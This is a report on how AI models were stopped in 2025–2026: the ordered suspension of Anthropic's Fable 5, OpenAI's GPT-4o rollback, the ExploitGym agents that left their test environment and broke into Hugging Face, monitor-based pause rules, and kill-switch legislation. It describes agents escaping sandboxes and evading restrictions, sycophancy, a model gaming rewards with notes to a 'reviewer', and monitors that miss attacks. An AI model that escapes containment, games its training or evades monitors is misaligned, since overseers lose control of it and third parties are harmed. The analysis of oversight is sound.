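Checking passports would not have been enough either. Many requests come from a business customer's software, which may send requests from hundreds of employees through one account. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such customers may have to control which of their own staff and automated tools can reach a restricted model. Anthropic could cut off an account, but only the customer might know the nationality of the person behind each request.

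Even so, officials may have wanted the broad result. If Anthropic's source is right, the 1 p.m. call demanded the removal of both models and didn't mention nationality. Export law then gave the government a quick way to compel the company. Hoefer argues, however, that this law fits a continuously available service awkwardly because it was developed around separate transfers of identifiable items. A regulator that wants a narrow stop should find out which switches the company has before writing the order.

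The shutdown was also broader than the hazard. Amazon's report concerned one way of getting one kind of answer, and Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier to block that behaviour. A developer can't build such a fix in an evening, so if the danger was real, it made sense to shut off the whole model first and narrow the stop later. Anthropic could at least shut off one model at a time, so customers could fall back on older models that kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

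### Copies on other companies' clouds

Anthropic could switch off its own service directly, but other companies also sold Fable 5. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had offered it both on a platform that Anthropic operates and through Bedrock, a service inside Amazon's own infrastructure. Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off access through Bedrock. AWS's notice, posted 36 minutes after Anthropic's, says that Anthropic asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon, which had reported the hazard, therefore controlled part of the kill switch.

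GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day in all versions of Copilot, its coding assistant. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced the same for a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) lists Microsoft's cloud among those that lost the model. The evidence for Google's cloud is indirect and comes from Anthropic's later promise to re-enable access there.

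The shutdown disrupted work in progress. According to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), everyone who tried to use Fable 5 in the company's coding chat got an error. Engineers then removed Fable 5 from the service, which lowered the error rate, but users still had to pick another model by hand. The State of AI reports that sessions already under way began to fail while new requests switched to another model without notice, which may have happened in products other than GitLab's. AWS had advertised Fable 5 as able to work for long periods without intervention. Interrupting such a task could leave a customer with half-changed code. The companies' notices do not give the number of interrupted tasks.

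GitLab's errors are nevertheless good evidence that the stop worked. GitLab's software was still sending requests and they failed, so the stop did not depend on GitLab doing anything. Requests through another reseller, Netlify, were also failing the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

Anthropic's public notices do not explain how it confirmed that every route had closed. The closest thing to an independent check is AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a page whose operators tested Anthropic's own service and the reseller OpenRouter every five minutes. At that rate they would have made about 5,200 checks on each route in 18 days. But those checks are weak evidence about any other route, just as Cloudflare's successes with one type of rule were weak evidence about another type. No one outside Anthropic could test whether its foreign employees had lost access, although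 the order covered them too.

### How access returned

Anthropic restored access in stages, starting with the most dangerous model, Mythos 5, for the fewest users. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote of "significant progress" in a letter, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports. The government could control access more selectively here because checking a list of organisations is much easier than checking the nationality of every user.

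Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, which Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) describes. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own products. The company promised to restore it on the three big clouds as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Bedrock the same day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

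*Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) told Vercel's customers that the model was unchanged and only the classifiers were new. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. This figure overstates the danger because, according to Anthropic, what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker, and the company also monitors use for repeated attempts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

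The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view fairly, the original decision is harder to understand, but the center's own report would be better evidence than the company's paraphrase.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the worst jailbreaks. The measure could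 become something like a clinical trial's stopping boundary, but it still lacks the most important part, a score at which Anthropic would withdraw a model.

### The steps that the shutdown tested

The shutdown gives better evidence about sending the order and making it take effect than about the other three steps of a stop. Anthropic had a few hours' notice on a Friday evening and had to involve other companies, but it appears to have closed every public route to the models. The stop also held until the government allowed it to end. One success doesn't rule out a high failure rate, but it is better evidence than a written procedure.

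The shutdown is much weaker evidence about noticing a hazard. Amazon found the jailbreak and took it to the government, so Anthropic's monitoring did not start the process. If there was no serious hazard to notice, as Anthropic would say, the episode did not test its monitoring at all.

The decision also came from outside Anthropic. Officials asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily and it refused, then complied within hours once the request had legal force. That is an encouraging sign that Anthropic obeys the law, but it doesn't show what the company would do if its own staff found a dangerous fault that no official knew about, and stopping the model meant losing customers shortly before a planned public share offering.

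The models also did nothing to keep themselves running. Anthropic and its distributors only had to refuse requests at services they controlled. They did not have to find software agents that had copied themselves elsewhere or recover a model that someone had already downloaded.

Customers had also had only three days to grow dependent on Fable 5. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Few of them could have rebuilt essential work around it in that time. After a year of use, a shutdown might be just as fast but leave a hospital without a system that its staff no longer knew how to replace.

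## AI developers stopping their own models, 2025–2026

Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to. AI developers have also stopped models voluntarily, and those cases are better evidence of what a company does when nobody compels it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, despite unease among its testers, and removed it within a week. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a security test continue after an alert. Two weeks later, AI agents taking the same test broke into another company's systems.

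### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced the withdrawal and blamed training that had relied too much on short-term user feedback. Someone who read only that account could have concluded that the fault had been hidden and was quickly fixed.

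A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the decision to release the update. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None had flagged sycophancy by name, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update based on those users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

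The pre-launch review therefore failed on demand at the decision stage. Testers had noticed something, but the people with stop authority chose not to use it. They also trusted user trials, which could hardly have warned them because people tend to like flattery. If a flattering update wins 80% of user trials and a sound one wins 70%, someone who starts at even odds should put the probability of flattery at only 53% after a win. If testers also feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 20% of sound ones, and the two signals are independent, their unease raises that probability to 77%.

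OpenAI's rules made it harder to act on the testers' doubts. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use, while tests for problems such as deception served more to track progress. The company has since promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. Delaying a launch on those grounds would be evidence that it keeps the promise.

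The rollback went much better. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had decided the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Making a quick partial fix before the full rollback suited a service that 500 million people were using each week.

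### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Between 11 and 13 July, *agents* (models that use tools and work through many steps without a person) left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's August technical report contains enough dates to reconstruct the timeline of the stop.

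| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders trace to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert, after agents overload an internal service | Responders take the service offline, and security tests resume on 7 July |
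| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A third alert | Responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence that links the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
| 23–29 July | One more copy from the same family of models, found on the 29th | OpenAI shuts the family down in stages |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe.

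In a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), 29 members of Congress asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident. The best opportunity was probably 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders had correctly traced the alert to agents misusing an internal service, so they had noticed the hazard and knew which test to stop. OpenAI's technical report concedes that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

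In a later letter, Casar (2026) wrote that OpenAI had allowed the tests to continue after both early alerts. This is right about the 27 June alert but imprecise about the 5 July one, since the tests resumed on 7 July and so must have been interrupted. The mistake in July was restarting the tests when staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about but did not understand that agents were working together. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Salem's operators made a similar mistake when they restarted the reactor without knowing that its breakers had failed.

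The final stop was also slow to reach every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work using the family of models had ended. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another *checkpoint* (a saved version of a model), which had been receiving little traffic.

Outside reviewers did not examine most of these events. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study events from 7 to 13 July. Casar gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning in May or the stop on 19 July. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but OpenAI itself provided the public account of who made which decisions.

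### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. An AI monitor reads the agents' actions and their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. They may end the experiment at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

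On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody finds a good reason to continue, much like the hold point that was missing at Macondo. The June alarm was true, so the responders could not have shown that it was false. They might still have argued that aggressive behaviour was normal in a hacking test, so the rule's effect depends on how OpenAI defines severe and false alerts.

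The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. If both 30-minute periods had run out, staff would have paused the agents by 13:03, before the next intrusion in OpenAI's chronology at 14:43.

A monitor that raises many false alarms would make the rule hard to maintain. If it sent 100 severe alerts, of which two were real, and staff cleared 80% of the false ones in time, they would still have to pause about 22 experiments, 20 of them needlessly. Researchers who kept losing work would press the responders to clear alerts faster, and the rule fails if a responder clears a real one. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

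Stopping a test also still depends on people responding to alerts. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and on tools to halt every test of a given kind across the company. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported in early September that people were still carrying out the shutdown process.

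### What a replay can show

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on those tests in July, so the claim comes from a *replay*, in which OpenAI ran the monitor on records of the agents' actions.

A replay can show that a monitor recognises a pattern of behaviour and how early it does so. This is worth knowing, because a monitor that missed the attack even in hindsight would be useless. But a single incident is weak evidence of how often the monitor would miss others. OpenAI's researchers also used findings from the investigation to make the monitor they applied to old records catch more of this kind of behaviour. The company doesn't say whether the monitor now in service includes those improvements. If it does, the replay tested the monitor on an incident that had already been used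 to improve it.

The result also doesn't include a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every test would have caught the July agents too, so OpenAI would also need to replay ordinary work and publish how often the monitor flagged it.

Old records also cannot test the human response. Staff received alerts 14 days and six days before the attack, so a lack of warning was not the main problem. Paging staff on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if someone had then paused the agents and the pause had reached all of them. To test this response, OpenAI could stage a harmless violation during real work, without telling the people on call, and measure how long the agents keep running. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check whether its controls work, which might come close to such a test if the probes also cover the pause.

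Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran a monitor on each of them ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 sometimes and 20 never. The 400 runs should not be treated as independent trials, since 28 of the attacks gave the same result all ten times. Because the attacks were specially designed, the results do not measure how often the monitor would miss everyday misconduct. They do identify 20 kinds of attack that it never caught, whereas OpenAI's replay identified none.

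### The pauses of August and September

Both companies stopped some of their work after the July disclosures, much of it *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each task, together with its scoring system, is called an *environment*.

| What stopped | What had to happen before a restart | Status by the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Work to strengthen and attack-test its research systems | Some research slowly resuming |
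| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Smaller trial runs, checks on safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | Restarted on 28 August |
| Outside security tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Testers adopt new safety practices | Resumed |
| Anthropic's own security tests, briefly | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and stronger isolation | Resumed |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | A similar monitor, and manual review of some environments | Mostly resumed, with some still paused |

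*Path to Astra*, a September post by OpenAI, reports that the company restarted its largest run. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said the run was on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving well. It may have had good results by then, but it had set no public threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether it restarted the run because the evidence met a standard or because it wanted to keep to its schedule.

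Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are easier to check. Before every test, a tester must confirm that the environment is sealed. The tester must also state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model exceeds those limits. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that the company restarted before finishing its own review of the incidents. The pause was narrower than some coverage suggested. Anthropic's post mentions only the higher-risk environments, whereas Nolan (2026) wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models.

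OpenAI stopped its own models again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI held back a product because of internal tests, which it failed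 to do with the GPT-4o update.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Six months before it paused those environments, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the company's safety commitments. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, and that it wanted to avoid slowing its development.

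The best argument for that exception is that a careful company's pause may put a careless one in front. Suppose a company has an even chance of being first to build a very powerful model, and its model would carry a 2% risk of disaster. Pausing would halve that risk but cut its chance of being first to 20%. If its rival's model would carry a 6% risk, the pause raises the overall risk from 4% to 5%. If the rival is equally careful, with a 2% risk, the pause lowers the overall risk from 2% to 1.8%. With these numbers, a unilateral pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's risk is below about 2.7%.

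The argument therefore depends on how dangerous the rival is, and a company that wants to keep going has an incentive to see its competitors as dangerous. It also assumes that the rival won't pause. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within weeks of each other, though each was responding to its own incidents and there is no sign of an agreement.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic restore its old promise. The index also criticizes developers' safety policies for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Anthropic still ranked first, with a grade of C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

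Anthropic says it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. That would address the problem of careless rivals, but no such arrangement existed when the company removed its own pledge. A public commitment is useful even if a company doesn't keep it, because outsiders know in advance when the company ought to stop and can more easily recognise when it fails to. An exception that depends on the size of a company's lead is hard for outsiders to check.

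### Stops that nobody outside had asked for

Most of these stops followed harm or somebody else's disclosure. Anthropic began looking through its test records two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It found that its models had broken into real computer systems, and that the earliest case, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office. Anthropic has acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Such stops are evidence that a developer will act once a problem is public and its reputation is at stake, but much weaker evidence that it would act on a private warning.

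Two earlier stops at Anthropic are more encouraging on that point. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Staff had noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and restored them only after repairing them. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the company had demanded either stop.

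Both examples come from Anthropic's 31 August post, which defended its record after the July incidents. A company doing that would naturally mention the warnings it acted on, and it may not know about those it missed. The April freeze did not prevent the break-ins because it covered training, not tests by outside partners.

The stops also did less commercial harm than withdrawing a successful product would have. OpenAI says its August measures caused significant expense and delay, but customers kept the models they were already using. The GPT-4o rollback replaced one version of a free-to-use chatbot with another, and the training pauses delayed products that nobody had bought yet. When officials asked Anthropic in June to withdraw a model that customers were paying for, the company refused until they ordered it to.

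OpenAI had three warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and none led to a lasting stop. The public knows this because the damage forced an investigation. If the agents had found nothing useful at Hugging Face and left no trace there, the warnings might have stayed in internal records. Casar has asked OpenAI how often in the past year its internally used models acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those cases it disclosed to anyone. He wrote that the company had not answered by 2 September. OpenAI's training pauses are public, but without those figures outsiders can't work out how often it failed to stop a model when it should have.

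## Laws that require AI systems to be stoppable

OpenAI could decide for itself whether to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the United States does not require developers of powerful AI models to keep a working way to intervene when a model misbehaves. Several proposals would change that, but they differ in who may order a stop, what the developer must be able to stop, whether anyone has to test that ability before an emergency, and who checks compliance.

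### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies. The rules would apply to a system if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

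The bill's text, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four things that such a company must be able to do:

- stop *inference*, the computing by which a model produces its answers
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as a risk
- shut the system down.

The bill directs DHS to consider requiring developers to be able to throttle a system, reduce its computing power, disable single capabilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these may matter most to a hospital that depends on the system. The bill does not itself require any of these measures, although Lieu's office says it requires the ability to "throttle" a system, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reducing computing power and disabling single capabilities among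 the duties.

DHS could order a stop after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry it out, so there would be no button in a government building. Before issuing an order, DHS would have to determine that one of these *covered incidents* had occurred:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
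- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase for the graduated measures DHS may ask companies to build, but the emergency power applies only after an incident has happened.

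The threshold of deaths and damage is clear, but it allows an order only after serious harm. The other triggers could apply earlier if somebody notices the behaviour, but concealment is hard to notice. The loss-of-control trigger is very broad. Read literally, it could cover a chatbot that flatters its users when its developer wanted it to be honest.

DHS would rely heavily on companies to report incidents, and they would have 15 days to do so after becoming aware of one. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had started that period, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack. The 15 days might not have started at all, because the staff on call did not think the alert justified a stop.

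### Whether the bill would cover the 2026 incidents

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. The bill's text probably doesn't cover either.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that this term covered the whole episode. OpenAI could also argue that it does not offer an unreleased model to others.

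The June case looks even weaker. The public evidence against Claude Fable 5 came from Amazon researchers who probed its safeguards, which sounds like structured testing. Nobody has reported deaths or damage from what they found, and the model was answering its users' questions rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

Fable 5 might also have failed the revenue test, because it had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in 2025. Unless DHS treated all of a company's models as one technology, a new model would escape the rules until the January after it had earned $500 million. DHS could close this gap in its required yearly update of the bill's definitions, but the gap affects the newest models, which people know least about.

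Being able to suspend particular users would not have solved Anthropic's main practical problem in June either. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, and the bill doesn't require it to find out.

### No drill before the emergency

The bill requires companies to "maintain" the ability to stop a system but not to demonstrate it, so a company's first full test of its kill switch could be a real emergency. After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review.

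DHS might read "maintain" as including regular tests, and it could use its investigative power to ask for evidence. It would also have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but these would be voluntary and could come three months after the binding rules.

Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would lose $500 million in 25 days. These penalties give companies a strong reason to obey an order, but a much weaker one to look for hidden faults beforehand.

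Suppose that a company has a 1% chance of receiving an order in a given year, and that its untested switch has a 20% chance of failing. If a failure took five days to fix and DHS imposed the maximum fine, the expected cost would be

0.01 × 0.20 × 5 × $20 million = $200,000 a year.

If a full drill cost more than that, the fines alone would not make it worthwhile. Requiring the drill itself would give companies a stronger reason to run it, because a company that skipped it would be in breach every day, whether or not an emergency occurred.

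The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company that tests its switch can therefore repair the defects it finds without fear of a fine. But a company that never tests gets the same 30 days, even if it discovers the defect during an emergency. Limiting the excuse to defects that companies find in their own drills would give them a reason to hold drills.

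The bill doesn't specify when an order ends or what a company must show before it restarts the system. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, but outsiders might still learn little about how the switches perform, because freedom of information laws wouldn't apply to the non-public information that companies submit.

### Where the federal bills stand

On 26 November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. His party has elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, so he will help set the agenda if the bill has to be reintroduced. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and that President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if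 they did. AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could cover a model still in training. The government would also license independent organisations to assess companies' practices and how they respond to the risks they detect. These organisations could examine a company before an emergency, but their reviews would not necessarily test its kill switch.

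The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later. The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways for organisations to find, track and control the AI agents they use. Tracking agents could help in an emergency because a company can't stop agents it doesn't know it is running. As WLRN describes it, the bill would not give any official the power to order a stop.

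### California's recommendations

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials to study whether the state should require a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Under the proposal, an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch was effective.

Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" under that bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill could therefore have applied to unreleased models, which Lieu's bill may miss.

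The officials' report came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it calls for "verified risk-containment protocols" and a state power to order an immediate shutdown. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying a news agency report, and *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, give more detail about how the power would work.

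| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop? | DHS | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not contain the danger |
| On what grounds? | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| What must the developer be able to do? | Stop inference, cut off some or all users, shut the system down | Stop training, disable agents and restrict access, in coordination with cloud companies |
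| Must anyone test this in advance? | No | Yes, periodically |
| Who checks? | DHS, after an order | Independent technical bodies |
| How soon must companies report an incident? | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe |
| When does an order end? | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |

Involving cloud companies would deal with a weakness that the June shutdown exposed, when Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off access to Fable 5 through Amazon's service. According to Al Bayan, the tests would also check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The officials acknowledge that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers.

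The usefulness of the tests will depend on what "verified" comes to mean. A verifier could read a company's shutdown plan to confirm that it is complete, or watch the company stop a real model and time it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to "demonstrate" their ability to shut models down, which suggests the second, stricter check. Legislators would need to write that check into the law, since a verifier short of time or money is likely to choose the easier one.

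### Whether California's verifiers could do the checking

SB 813, a California law that Newsom signed in September, sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which can review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. Testing a kill switch would fit that description. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria these organisations must meet, so it may be some time before any can start. The September order also raised the question of whether California should require developers to host verifiers in their offices, which suggests that SB 813 does not already require this.

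*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Newsom has drafted legislation and said on 23 November that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. If lawmakers agree, California could have the power to order a shutdown more than four months before the criteria for verifiers are due. Until they pass legislation, the recommendations have no legal force.

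Keeping verifiers independent is also difficult. Rif Saurous, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies so that the work would continue. The officials suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. It could also revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough. Assigned auditors would have less to lose by reporting that a switch had failed, although they would still need the company's cooperation to test a live system.

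Federal law might also remove the checks while leaving the shutdown power in place. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If courts applied that to California's plan, the state might still be able to order a stop but could not require anyone to verify in advance that the stop would work. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would keep stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill text had not been released. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its existing frontier AI law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

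### Europe's stop button and recall power

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The overseer would usually be an employee of the bank or employer using the system. The Act requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

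Providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, but Article 14 doesn't require regular drills of the stop button once customers are using the system. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider also assesses its own compliance. EU rules for algorithmic trading are more specific, since they require firms to test an algorithm's off switch before launch.

The stop-button duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

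Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

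These provisions don't require a provider to show beforehand that it could carry out a recall. A company that runs a model only on its own servers could probably withdraw it quickly, but one that has let people download the model could stop offering it without being able to delete their copies. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so its record as of late November covered less than four months. Even a vigilant regulator might find no reason to recall a model in that time.

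### Federal agencies' own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to stop using any *high-impact AI* system that does not meet minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight.

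This trigger is much easier to apply than "imminent catastrophe" because an official only has to establish whether the agency did the required test, not predict what the system will do. Its weakness is that the agency judges its own compliance, and the person who can waive the rule works for the same organisation as the people who want to keep a system.

Agencies also publish inventories of the AI they use, but a retired system was not necessarily stopped by the rule. Suppose ten of an agency's high-impact systems miss a required practice. The agency grants waivers for seven and retires three, two of them because their contracts expired. The inventory would show three retired systems, although the rule stopped only one. To compare the number of stops with the number of occasions that called for one, outsiders would need to know how many systems missed a practice and the reason for each waiver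 and retirement. That comparison is impossible for most of the review boards in the first section.

### Arguments over a mandated kill switch

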